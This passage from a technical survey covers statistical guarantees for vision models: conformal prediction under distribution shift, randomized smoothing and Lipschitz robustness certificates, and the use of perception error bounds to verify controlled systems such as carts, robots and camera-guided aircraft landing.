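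This guarantee covers only the long-run average. After a sudden change, the system can miss the true label on many images in a row and make up for it later with oversized sets. It can also keep missing the same rare class. The system needs true labels throughout. A factory that inspects a random sample of its parts could update the level using only that sample, but in a hospital that learns the diagnosis months later, the level would adjust too slowly.

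### Allowing for shift in advance

Another approach is to choose sets that keep the target coverage for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. Han and colleagues cite a method of this kind by Cauchois and colleagues. The simplest version uses total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. If this distance is at most 0.05, coverage at a fixed threshold can fall by at most five percentage points, so calibrating for 95% coverage guarantees at least 90%.

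In the sketch audit, raising CLIP's target to 95% gave 92.8% average coverage, but the average set grew from 26.7 labels to 49.1. The user also has to choose the distance, and can't tell from the calibration images how different next year's images will be. If the real distance is larger than the chosen one, the guarantee no longer holds.

Alijani and Najjaran (2025), in *WQLCP*, try to measure the shift from the images themselves. They train a network to compress and redraw images, expecting it to redraw unfamiliar ones badly. A high redrawing error over the new images makes the threshold more lenient. The full method also weights the calibration images by their redrawing errors. With a 90% target, its best version had 94% coverage on ImageNet-V2, 85% on ImageNet-R and 74% on ImageNet-A. These results were mostly better than those of the standard methods, and the sets were fairly small, but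 the shortfalls on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A contradict the paper's statement that the method preserves the finite-sample guarantee.

The weights also don't work as described. Each one is the calibration image's redrawing error divided by the new image's error. For any new image, all the weights have the same denominator, which cancels out when the method finds the threshold, so the new image has no effect on the weighting. The weights also aren't density ratios, so the theorem for weighted conformal prediction doesn't apply.

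### Labelling new images

The most dependable remedy is to label a random sample of the new images and calibrate again. When Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 images from the two unfamiliar CAMELYON17 hospitals, coverage returned to the target. They point out that repeating this for every hospital could be a heavy burden. It seems manageable for a single threshold, which needs only a few hundred labels each time, but separate thresholds for each class need many more.

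It would be much cheaper to use unlabelled images, but Han and colleagues prove that these can't in general determine efficient class thresholds, however many there are. Here is the argument for the factory with the new steel supplier:

1. In 5% of the new photographs there is an obvious crack, which the classifier recognizes easily. In another 10% there is a faint line, and "cracked" gets a bad score.
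2. Imagine two possible worlds with the same photographs. In one, the faint lines are all harmless. In the other, they are all cracks.
3. The old labelled photographs and the new unlabelled ones look the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these returns the same sets.
4. In the second world, 15% of parts are cracked, so a method with 90% coverage for cracks can miss at most 1.5% of all parts. It must include "cracked" for at least 85% of the faint lines.
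5. In the first world, those extra labels are useless. A method that is valid in both worlds must return unnecessarily large sets in the first.

More photographs would give a more precise estimate of how common faint lines are, but they wouldn't reveal what the lines indicate. The same two-world example shows that, without new labels, nobody can certify an error rate if the joint distribution of images and labels can change in any way.

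The proof doesn't apply if something links the old and new distributions. Under covariate shift, a faint line means the same as before, so the old labels still show what it means, provided the calibration set could have contained such photographs. Under label shift, the old threshold for each class remains valid. A known limit on how much the joint distribution of images and labels can change also rules out some of the possible worlds. Someone has to justify such an assumption from knowledge of the factory, because unlabelled photographs can't show that the meaning of a faint line is unchanged.

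Old class thresholds can still help despite the proof. In tests by Han and colleagues with a CLIP model, using them in place of a single threshold raised coverage in the worst class from 19% to 86% when the images changed from clip art to photographs. On a different collection, where the images changed from sketches to photographs, coverage in the worst class rose from 46% to 62%, but average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%, and the sets almost tripled in size. The old thresholds alone were not enough to predict which result would occur.

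With new labels, the method of Han and colleagues guarantees the target coverage in all K classes at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. It finds a cautious position in the sorted scores of each class, using a binomial calculation with δ/(2K) in place of δ. A class can have a finite threshold only if its number of labelled images is at least

ln( δ/(2K) ) / ln(1 − α), rounded up

For 1,000 classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 101 images per class, or 101,000 in total. A class with fewer images appears in every prediction set.

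At this minimum, the threshold is the highest of the 101 scores, which gives about 99% coverage on average and makes the sets large. In a test on 60 types of human action, the minimum was 74 labels per class. With 79 labels, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class thresholds, and with 149 they were still 2.25 times as large. Halving the error in every threshold takes about four times as many labels. The proof shows that no method with fixed numbers of labels per class can improve on this rate in general.

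Ordinary class thresholds need only nine labels per class, but they don't guarantee coverage in all the classes at once. When Sharma and Dutta used 15 labelled sketches for each of the thousand classes, coverage in the worst class was only 50% to 55%.

These totals assume that someone can collect the same number of images from every class. Han and colleagues simulated random labelling with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. They drew enough labels to average the required 91 per class, but 59% of the classes still had no finite threshold. The factory's five bins need only 51 labels each, or 255 in total, but inspectors who pick parts at random will again have to label far more to find enough cracked ones.

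## Certifying a prediction against changes to the image

The guarantees so far average over many images. A robustness certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer for a single photograph won't change as long as changes to the image stay within the certified radius. It needs no label and holds whether the photograph was taken under the old lamp or the new one.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues replace a classifier's single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the image. The user chooses a noise level σ and a failure probability δ, then takes four steps:

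1. Make 100 copies of the photograph, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Classify them and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the candidate answer.
3. Compute p, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

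certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. Step 2 needs fresh copies because the class predicted most often on the first 100 may have come first partly by luck.

The proof uses the classifier that, among all those with the same p, would lose votes fastest as the image changes. Its boundary is flat, at right angles to the change, and at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the image a distance r towards this boundary lowers the vote share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches the certified radius. Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes.

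With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives:

| Noisy copies | Share that agree | Lower limit p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.897 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.989 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.99993 | 1.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 0.9999993 | 2.4 |

Even when every copy agrees, a hundred times as many copies raise the radius only from 1.9 to 2.4.

The certificate covers the vote, not the original classifier, which may still change its answer after a tiny alteration. The certificate can also be false with probability δ for each photograph, so if δ is 0.001, about ten of 10,000 certified photographs could have radii that are too large. If an attacker has already altered the photograph by less than the radius, the unaltered original would have received the same answer.

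In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Taking a vote over 100 noisy copies, without computing a radius, took 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the radius, because the vote may be nearly tied at that distance.

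### What a radius of 1.9 allows

The radius is a Euclidean distance, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A change within the radius can alter a few pixels a lot or the whole photograph slightly. If all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image change by the same amount, a radius of 1.9 lets each change by up to 1.9/√150,528, or about 1.25 grey levels out of 255.

Brightening the factory's photograph by two levels is harmless, but it changes the image by a distance of 3.0, which is outside the certified radius of 1.91. The hairline crack changes it by only 1.86, which is inside. So if the system certifies a photograph of a sound part as "sound" with this radius, it must also call the part sound after the crack appears, which is wrong even though the certificate is valid. A larger certified radius is not always an improvement, because no Euclidean radius can include the brightening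 and exclude the crack.

### Why the number of pixels matters

Security research often assumes an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. The ℓ∞ norm measures the size of such an attack as the largest change to any one value. It is one of the ℓq norms, which add up the q-th powers of the absolute changes and take the q-th root. Euclidean distance is ℓ2, and ℓ∞ is the limit as q grows.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each of the d pixel values from one symmetric, continuous distribution with variance σ². They asked what radius is safe for every classifier whose two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under the noise, with p₁ at least one half. They proved that

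ℓq radius ≤ σ / (2√2 × d^(1/2 − 1/q)) × ( 1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂ )

For ℓ∞, the limit shrinks as 1/√d. For ℓ2, the exponent is zero and d disappears.

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all d pixel values. Moving every value by ε shifts the sum by εd, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. A shift of about σ/√d per value can therefore change the vote. This shift is tiny in ℓ∞, but its Euclidean length is about σ in any dimension, so the result does not extend to the Euclidean case.

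A tighter version covers a family of bell-shaped noise distributions that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise. For the unanimous vote above, with σ = 0.5 and all remaining probability on the runner-up, no distribution in this family could guarantee more than about 4 grey levels per value. Gaussian noise guarantees 1.25.

Whether the Euclidean radius avoids shrinking as d grows also depends on the noise. Kumar and colleagues also proved that if each value's noise is uniform between two limits, the Euclidean radius shrinks as 1/√d too. With uniform noise of the same variance, the radius for this photograph would be below 0.005.

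Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. They require the guarantee to work for every base classifier whenever the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more than a stated gap g. For an ℓq radius ε with q of at least 2, the noise variance per value must then average at least

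ε² × d^(1 − 2/q) × (1 − g) / (800 g²)

If an attacker may change every value by 8 levels and the leading answer is 50 percentage points ahead, the noise on the factory's photograph would need a standard deviation of at least 155 levels out of 255, which would hide the part. Blum and colleagues conclude that the usual method for ℓ∞, dividing the Gaussian radius by √d, is close to the best possible with smoothing.

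These theorems limit only certificates that must hold for every classifier with the same vote shares. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue that testing the classifier with several kinds of noise would reveal more about its decision boundary and support larger radii. In a test on small photographs, slightly wider noise made the correct answer more common for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the standard certificate could not have been the best possible for those images. Their general method shows that better certificates are possible, but it is not yet practical because the number of noise distributions it needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

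### What the noise costs in accuracy

The theorem does not apply to Gaussian smoothing for Euclidean distance, but the classifier still has to recognize very noisy images. Saremi and Srivastava (2020) point out in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* that in high dimensions nearly all Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d. For the factory's photograph at σ = 0.5, this length is 194, about a hundred times the certified radius.

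Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. The reason is that a 224-by-224 image has 16 pixels for each pixel of a 56-by-56 version, and averaging those 16 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of four. If σ can therefore be four times as large, so can the certified radius. But the same visible change also has four times the L2 norm on the larger image, so the certificate still covers the same number of grey levels per pixel.

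Current systems remove much of the noise from each copy before classifying it, an idea that Saremi and Srivastava tested on handwritten digits. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier. One such system uses BEiT, a large classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet without smoothing, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). In tests by Sun, Mao and Vechev (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025), the smoothed version classified 74.4% of images correctly at σ = 0.5 and 56.0% at σ = 1.

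Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system both classifies correctly and certifies to a given radius. The table shows recent results on ImageNet.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Denoising, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Denoising, σ chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
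| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | | 22.4% | | |

For comparison, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1 in 2019. The zero in the first row is due to the number of noisy copies, because with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 1.6.

Sun and colleagues' system, in the third row, uses a second smoothed model to choose σ for each image. The certificate is valid as long as that choice stays the same throughout the certified region, so they also certify the choice and report the smaller of the two radii. Their method beats an earlier one of the same kind at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than both. The main benefit is that the same system also certifies some images at radius 2.

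Another approach is to smooth parts of the image separately. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) split each two-by-two block of pixels along its diagonals to make two smaller images. They smooth each one and add the vote shares. If both votes are as decisive as the vote on the full image would have been, the radius is √2 times as large, so the same radius needs less noise. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by 3.6 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on how they trained the classifiers. They tested only 500 images, so the smallest gain amounts to 18 images.

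The Euclidean radius doesn't shrink as 1/√d at a fixed noise level, although Xia and colleagues present their splitting method as a remedy for such shrinkage. The bound they quote multiplies 5/√d by the typical length of the noise, which for Gaussian noise is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and leave about 5σ. Their graph shows a decline because they set σ to 1/√d. The method is still valid, but its benefit is a constant factor.

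Randomized smoothing is also slow, and Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) found in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* that most improvements to it add more computation. They also warn that certificates for the original base model don't cover a smaller version made to save time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Such a calculation gives a guarantee for the real network only if it also bounds the error of the approximation.

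### Networks with a built-in limit

A Lipschitz network avoids sampling altogether. Its designers limit how far its outputs can move when the input moves, and the limit, L, is called a Lipschitz constant. If L is 1, changing the image by a distance r changes the list of class scores by a distance of at most r. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for Euclidean distance:

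certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

With L = 1 and scores of 3.1 for "sound" and 1.7 for "scratched", the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. One run of the network produces both the prediction and the certificate, and the certificate has no failure probability.

Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit, which is usually far too high. If each of fifty layers can double a change, the limit is 2⁵⁰ and the certified radius is practically zero. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1 and train the network to keep its scores far apart. Transformers need a different design because their central component, the standard attention layer, has no finite constant.

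*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes such a network with two billion parameters. It mixes information between neighbouring parts of the image by shifting features sideways, which leaves all distances unchanged. At radius 1, its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network but less than half of what smoothing achieves. A version trained for a radius of 0.14 had a certified accuracy of 41.2% and an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. Doubling the model from one billion parameters added only about one percentage point at either radius. If a conveyor belt moves too fast for the system to classify thousands of noisy copies of each image, a Lipschitz network may still be the only practical choice.

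### Bounding the share of harmful changes

Probabilistic robustness is a weaker property but much easier to guarantee. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines it as the proportion of randomly altered images that keep the correct label. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the idea to Webb and colleagues in 2018. The user must specify a distribution of changes, such as the noise of a particular sensor.

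Estimating this share is the same problem as bounding an error rate, with altered copies of one photograph in place of test images. To show with probability at least 1 − δ that the true share of harmful changes is no more than m above the observed share, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2m²)

At δ = 0.001, a margin of one percentage point takes about 34,500 copies. If the model makes no errors, 688 copies are enough to show, by the zero-failure rule, that at most 1% of changes cause an error.

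*Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) uses sampling to find how large the changes can be before the classifier makes too many errors. It draws random changes up to a small size, measures the error rate, and increases the size until that rate exceeds half the tolerated error rate, which leaves room for sampling error.

An attacker can defeat a classifier that easily passes this test. Suppose the boundary between "sound" and "cracked" is flat near the photograph and 0.05 away. In 150,528 dimensions, a random change of length 1.9 points almost entirely along the boundary and typically moves the image only 0.005 towards it. The chance that such a change crosses the boundary is about 10^(−24), so no feasible number of samples would reveal the problem. An attacker who can find the right direction needs a change less than a thirtieth as long.

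Smoothing uses the same kind of sample to reach a stronger conclusion. If the base classifier gives the same answer on 100,000 noisy copies of an image, then with 99.9% confidence it would give a different answer on at most 0.007% of all noisy copies. When the shared answer is correct, this bound is a form of probabilistic robustness. The user can also rule out that any change within a distance of 1.9 alters the answer, but only by replacing the base classifier with a vote over noisy copies.

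*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that sampling can establish probabilistic robustness only as a probability about a probability, but this is true of every bound in which δ limits the chance of a misleading sample. The choice of changes seems a more serious weakness, because the result is little use if the real sensor noise differs from the noise in the test. For accidental noise that a factory has measured, the weaker, probabilistic guarantee is often more useful than a worst-case one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for some classes of problems, learning a probabilistically robust classifier takes no more data than ordinary learning and loses almost no accuracy, whereas protection against the worst case can take an arbitrarily large amount of data.

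### Rotation, blur and lighting

*Position* (2025) notes that standard smoothing certificates cover changes that add a value to each pixel. A rotation by a few degrees looks small to a person, but it moves edges across many pixels, so the rotated image can be very far from the original in Euclidean distance. Two methods cited in *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* and *TSS*, randomize the transformation itself.

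Brightness is the simplest case. For each of many copies of a photograph, the factory draws one random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 levels and adds it to every pixel value. Because the copies differ only in brightness, the formula of Cohen and colleagues applies in one dimension. If 99% of 100,000 copies agree, the answer can't change for any brightness shift of up to 20 × 2.29, or about 46 levels. This certificate covers the harmless two-level brightening and still lets the classifier react to a crack.

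Blur needs a different calculation, because nobody can apply a negative amount of it. Gaussian blurs combine by adding their variances, so the factory can draw a random variance from an exponential distribution with mean v. An extra blur of variance a multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by at most e^(a/v), and the vote is safe as long as

a < v × ln( 1/(2(1 − p)) )

With v = 4 square pixels and p = 0.989, the limit is 15.3, which corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of 3.9 pixels.

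Both calculations require that two changes in a row equal one change of the same kind. Brightness shifts don't meet this requirement when pixels reach pure black or white, because a second shift can't restore the lost detail. Rotations meet it only approximately because the computer has to estimate values between pixels, so turning an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 doesn't give exactly the same pixels as turning it by 15. A strict certificate has to bound these differences too.

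A certificate for brightness and another for rotation don't cover a photograph that is both darker and tilted. Real conditions are even harder to describe with a few numbers. Rain hides some parts of a scene and puts reflections on others, and a dim room both lowers brightness and adds sensor noise. A new viewpoint can reveal a side of an object that the first photograph doesn't show, so no transformation of that photograph could produce the new view. For changes of this kind, a team still needs new labelled photographs.

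### Prediction sets that survive small changes

Robust conformal prediction keeps its coverage when someone alters each new image by a distance of up to ε. The factory calibrates on unaltered photographs, as usual. For a new photograph, it keeps a bin if some image within ε of it could give that bin a score at or below the threshold. The unaltered original is one of those images, so the set contains the true bin whenever the ordinary set for the original would, and coverage stays at 90%.

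Nobody can check every nearby image, so the method needs a limit on how fast the score can change. Smoothing provides one. The factory averages each bin's score over noisy copies, for the calibration photographs as well as the new one. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the usual threshold is t, it becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(t) + ε/σ )

A strict guarantee must also allow for the error in estimating each average from a limited number of copies.

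With a Lipschitz network, the calculation is exact and takes one run. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, a score of one minus the softmax probability changes by at most √2/4 × ε, or about 0.354ε, so the factory adds that amount to the threshold.

The guarantee requires larger sets. Suppose each version gave the ambiguous photograph from the earlier example the same scores as before, with a threshold of 0.81 and a set of "scratched or cracked". For ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.916 with smoothing and 0.898 with the Lipschitz network, which adds "dented" to both sets. For ε = 1, both versions return all five bins, although a change of that length spread over the whole photograph is less than one grey level per value. Classifiers trained to separate the classes more widely could give smaller sets.

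A team can also leave the sets as they are and bound how much coverage an attacker could remove. It measures the fraction of separate test images whose true label would stay in the set after the worst possible change, then subtracts a margin for sampling error. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) computes worst-case coverage for ordinary sets on ImageNet, using 15,000 images for calibration and 35,000 for evaluation. With that many evaluation images, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is only 1.1 percentage points at δ = 0.0001. In the paper's tests, Lipschitz networks gave less pessimistic bounds than CROWN, a method for verifying ordinary networks. CROWN was also too slow for the larger datasets.

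## Carrying image-error bounds into a system that acts

Suppose the factory buys a cart that steers by camera as it carries parts along an aisle. An error bound on the estimate from a single photograph doesn't show that the cart will stay clear of the shelves, because each estimate affects the steering, and the steering determines where the cart takes its next photograph.

### From an image to a safe path

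Engineers can get from one to the other in four steps:

1. A network turns each image into the few numbers that the controller needs, such as the cart's distance from the centre of the aisle.
2. On test runs where they know the true position, the engineers measure the network's errors and calculate a bound on them.
3. They design a controller that tolerates any error within the bound.
4. From the cart's equations of motion, they compute every position it could reach with errors of that size, and check that none of them touches a shelf. This is known as reachability analysis.

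Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* to avoid modelling the camera. After the second step, the calculation uses only the size of the error, not the 150,528 pixel values.

Suppose the cart starts in the centre of the aisle and, at each step, corrects half of the offset that the network estimates. If every estimate is within 10 cm of the true offset, the cart always stays within 10 cm of the centre. From 10 cm away, correcting half of the true offset leaves 5 cm, and the estimation error adds at most another 5 cm. The cart is therefore safe if it has 15 cm of clearance on each side when centred.

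The reachability analysis covers the worst case, so the guarantee is probabilistic only because the error bound is. If the errors stay within the bound for the whole trip on 95% of trips, the cart stays clear of the shelves on at least 95% of trips. A bound that holds for 95% of photographs is much weaker, since one very bad estimate can make the cart hit a shelf.

### The cost of many steps

Suppose a trip takes 100 steps. If each estimate is within its bound 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 100 are within their bounds on only 0.6% of trips. By the union bound, setting α to 0.05/100, or 0.0005, at each step keeps all 100 within their bounds on at least 95% of trips.

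A conformal threshold with that α is finite only with at least 1,999 calibration cases. Each case has to be a separate trip, because the threshold for step 40 comes from the errors at step 40 on different trips. A one-minute trip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 steps and would need at least 35,999 calibration trips.

As with the four sides of a runway box, the union bound is looser than necessary when failures occur together, and a dirty lens or a badly lit aisle tends to spoil many frames of the same trip. It is usually better to give each trip one score, its largest error. The ordinary conformal threshold then covers the whole trip, and 19 trips are enough for a finite threshold at 95%. But the worst moment of a trip then sets the bound for every other moment. Cleaveland and colleagues reduced this problem in 2024 by weighting the errors at each step before taking the largest. They use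 separate trips to choose weights that give wider bounds to steps with typically large errors.

### Bounds that depend on the system's state

Errors often depend more on what the machine is doing than on the time. Fast motion, for example, blurs an image whenever it happens. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore divide the possible states, such as positions and speeds, into regions and calibrate a bound for each region. A run's score for a region is the largest error while the system is in that region. The union bound then covers the regions instead of the time steps. With seven regions, each one gets an α of 0.05/7, and 139 runs through each region are enough to calibrate its bound.

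The researchers tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to roll back first to gain speed. A network estimated the car's position from an image, but the controller received the true speed. The researchers used 500 runs to choose the regions with a search algorithm, and another 1,500 runs to set the bounds.

Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment in December 2025 with a better-tuned version of the time-based method. The table shows the range of positions the car could be in on a track 1.8 units long, with a 95% target over 90 steps.

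| Error bounds | Widest range at any step | Ranges added over all steps | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary with time | 0.177 | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| 2 regions | 0.456 | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 0.168 | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 0.115 | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |

In the first paper, using seven regions roughly halved the widest range, from 0.225 to 0.115. Giving the time-based method more runs for choosing its weights closed almost half of that gap. The rest of the improvement looks real, but it takes about five times as much computing, because a range of positions that crosses a boundary between regions splits into separate cases.

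Geng and colleagues present the experiment as a test under distribution shift because they blurred the images after training the network on unblurred ones. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the shift affected only the network, not the conformal guarantee. In a second experiment, on a small racing car that measured distances with a laser scanner instead of a camera, the reachable area was almost the same with regions (2.456 m²) as with the time-based method (2.469 m²).

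### When steering changes the images

The Mountain Car guarantee requires the calibration runs and the later runs to use the same controller. The engineers meet this requirement because they use the bounds only to check the controller, which they leave unchanged. If they used the bounds to design a more careful controller, the car would take different paths and photograph the hill from different places, so the old bounds might be wrong. If they then recalibrated and redesigned the controller, the paths would change again.

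In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) gave an early answer by keeping the machine close to places where its network has already worked. They assume that the network's error changes smoothly with position. Suppose the cart's error is at most 4 cm in the centre of the aisle, where the engineers took the training photographs, and grows by at most 0.6 cm for each centimetre away from it. At 10 cm from the centre, the error is at most 10 cm, so by the earlier calculation the cart never goes more than 10 cm from the centre. If the error could grow by a full centimetre for each centimetre, this argument would give no limit on how far the cart could go.

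Their theorem generalizes this example. If the planned path stays on the training points, then

estimation error ≤ R / (1 − S × Φ)

where R is the largest error at the training points, S is the most that the error grows per unit of distance, and Φ is the largest deviation in position that the controller allows per unit of error. For the cart, Φ is 1, and 4/(1 − 0.6) is 10. The product S × Φ has to be below 1, and S has to be valid out to the distance that the machine might reach.

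The smoothness is with respect to the machine's position and speed, not the image's pixels, so the number of samples needed to estimate S doesn't depend on image size. But the number of samples grows quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with ten points in each direction has 100 points for two variables and a million for six.

The assumption is still hard to justify. A finite sample can miss the steepest growth, and the safety margin that Dean and colleagues add to the observed value depends on another smoothness constant that nobody knows exactly. For example, glare from a window can make the error jump within a few centimetres. But the approach worked well in their driving simulation, where controllers that met the theorem's condition kept the car near its training data, while standard ones let it drift away until the position estimates failed.

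### Calibrating on whole rooms

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, remove the dependence on the controller by making the room, instead of the image, the unit of calibration. Their four-legged robot has to cross a room without hitting any chairs, using a detector that draws a three-dimensional box around each one. The calibration has four steps:

1. Simulate 400 rooms with one to five chairs each, and run the detector from 2,000 positions in every room.
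2. For each room, find the smallest margin that makes the boxes cover all the visible chairs from every one of those positions. This margin is the room's score.
3. Sort the 400 scores and take a conformal threshold.
4. In a new room, enlarge every box by the threshold, and let the robot move only through space that it can see is free.

If the new room's score is at or below the threshold, the boxes are large enough from all 2,000 positions, so the guarantee holds whichever positions the robot visits. Only the rooms have to be exchangeable. The target was 85% of rooms, with δ = 0.01, so about 43 of the 400 scores can lie above the threshold, compared with about 60 for a guarantee on average.

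The resulting margin was about 0.73 metres, enough to block much of a room 8 metres wide. But in a room where the boxes are large enough from every position, any spot that appears free in even one view is free. The robot can therefore treat a spot as occupied only if it appears occupied in every view so far, and the blocked area shrinks within a few views.

In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot never hit a chair. A comparison method, which averaged the detector's errors over positions as well as rooms, mistook part of a chair for free space in 54% of rooms and led to collisions in 14%. When Dixit and colleagues made the planner put more weight on getting close to the goal, its mistakes rose to 64% of rooms, although its collisions fell to 2%. With whole-room calibration, such mistakes rose only from 0% to 2% of rooms.

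They then tried 30 arrangements of real chairs. The robot was safe in 27 of them, while the comparison method led to collisions in half. The result is encouraging but doesn't confirm the 85% target, because three failures in 30 trials give a 95% upper limit of about 24% on the failure rate. The real rooms also had four to eight chairs, so they were not exchangeable with the simulated ones. The guarantee also requires that the chairs stay still and that the robot knows its own position.

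### Predicting failures before they happen

Another approach is to leave the controller unchanged and train a second network to warn when it is about to fail. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) does this for a drone flying among obstacles and a robot arm picking up mugs. Until the first warning, the robot behaves as it would without the second network, so the warnings don't change the images that lead up to them. Each complete run counts as one example, so the frames within a run don't have to be independent.

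The guarantee is a PAC-Bayes bound on the share of runs with a wrong prediction, either a missed failure or a false alarm. For the drone, training the prior took 10,000 simulated environments, and computing the bound took another 10,000. With randomly placed obstacles, the bound was 12.8%, close to the 10.1% error rate measured in simulation. On the real drone, one prediction in 15 was wrong, and it was a false alarm.

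With one of the arm's three controllers, 4 of 30 predictions were wrong. That rate, 13.3%, is slightly above the bound of 13.0%, but one fewer mistake would have lowered it to 10%, so it is no real evidence against the bound. Thirty trials are also too few to confirm the bound.

Farid and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes with conformal prediction only on an artificial problem in which each observation is a single number. The conformal predictors met their 5% target on average over many training sets, but many individual predictors missed it. This is a fair criticism of average guarantees, and the tissue classifier of Kladny and colleagues showed the same spread. Split conformal prediction can reduce the share of bad predictors just by using the stricter threshold that Dixit and colleagues used for their rooms, although Farid and colleagues suggest that such a reduction is difficult with conformal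 prediction.

A low overall rate of wrong predictions can be misleading when failures are rare. If 99% of runs succeed, a network that never gives a warning is wrong in only 1% of them. Farid and colleagues therefore also put separate bounds on the share of failures missed and the share of false alarms. The number of failures in the data limits how tight the bound on missed failures can be. If a controller succeeds in 99.9% of runs, 10,000 runs contain only about ten failures. Even if a finished predictor caught all ten, the 95% upper limit on the share it misses would be 26%.

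A warning system can also report the chance that the machine will be safe a few seconds later. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023) estimates this chance from recent images of a simulated racing car and of a cart balancing a pole. The researchers found that over long periods, a well-calibrated chance was easier to produce than a correct yes-or-no answer. To bound the calibration error, they draw many random batches from the same validation data and take a conformal threshold over the batches' errors. The rank argument then applies to one more batch from that data, but a batch from new runs could have a larger error.

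### Landing an aircraft by camera

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a learned component's designers intend it to work, such as the surroundings, the region and the time of day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety authorities recommend training data that represent this domain, and that EASA also stresses the need to detect inputs unlike the training data. For a statistical bound, the domain describes the population the test images should come from, but not how common each condition is within it. A test set with 1% of its images taken in haze shows little about a model's error rate during a week of haze at one airport.

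A runtime monitor checks the system during each landing and can reject its output. Dario and colleagues group monitors by what they check. Some check that the aircraft is within its design domain, for example that visibility is good enough. Others compare the image with the training images, and others detect signs that the model is failing, such as a runway that disappears between two frames. An aircraft may need all of these, because a model can work on an unfamiliar image and fail on an ordinary one.

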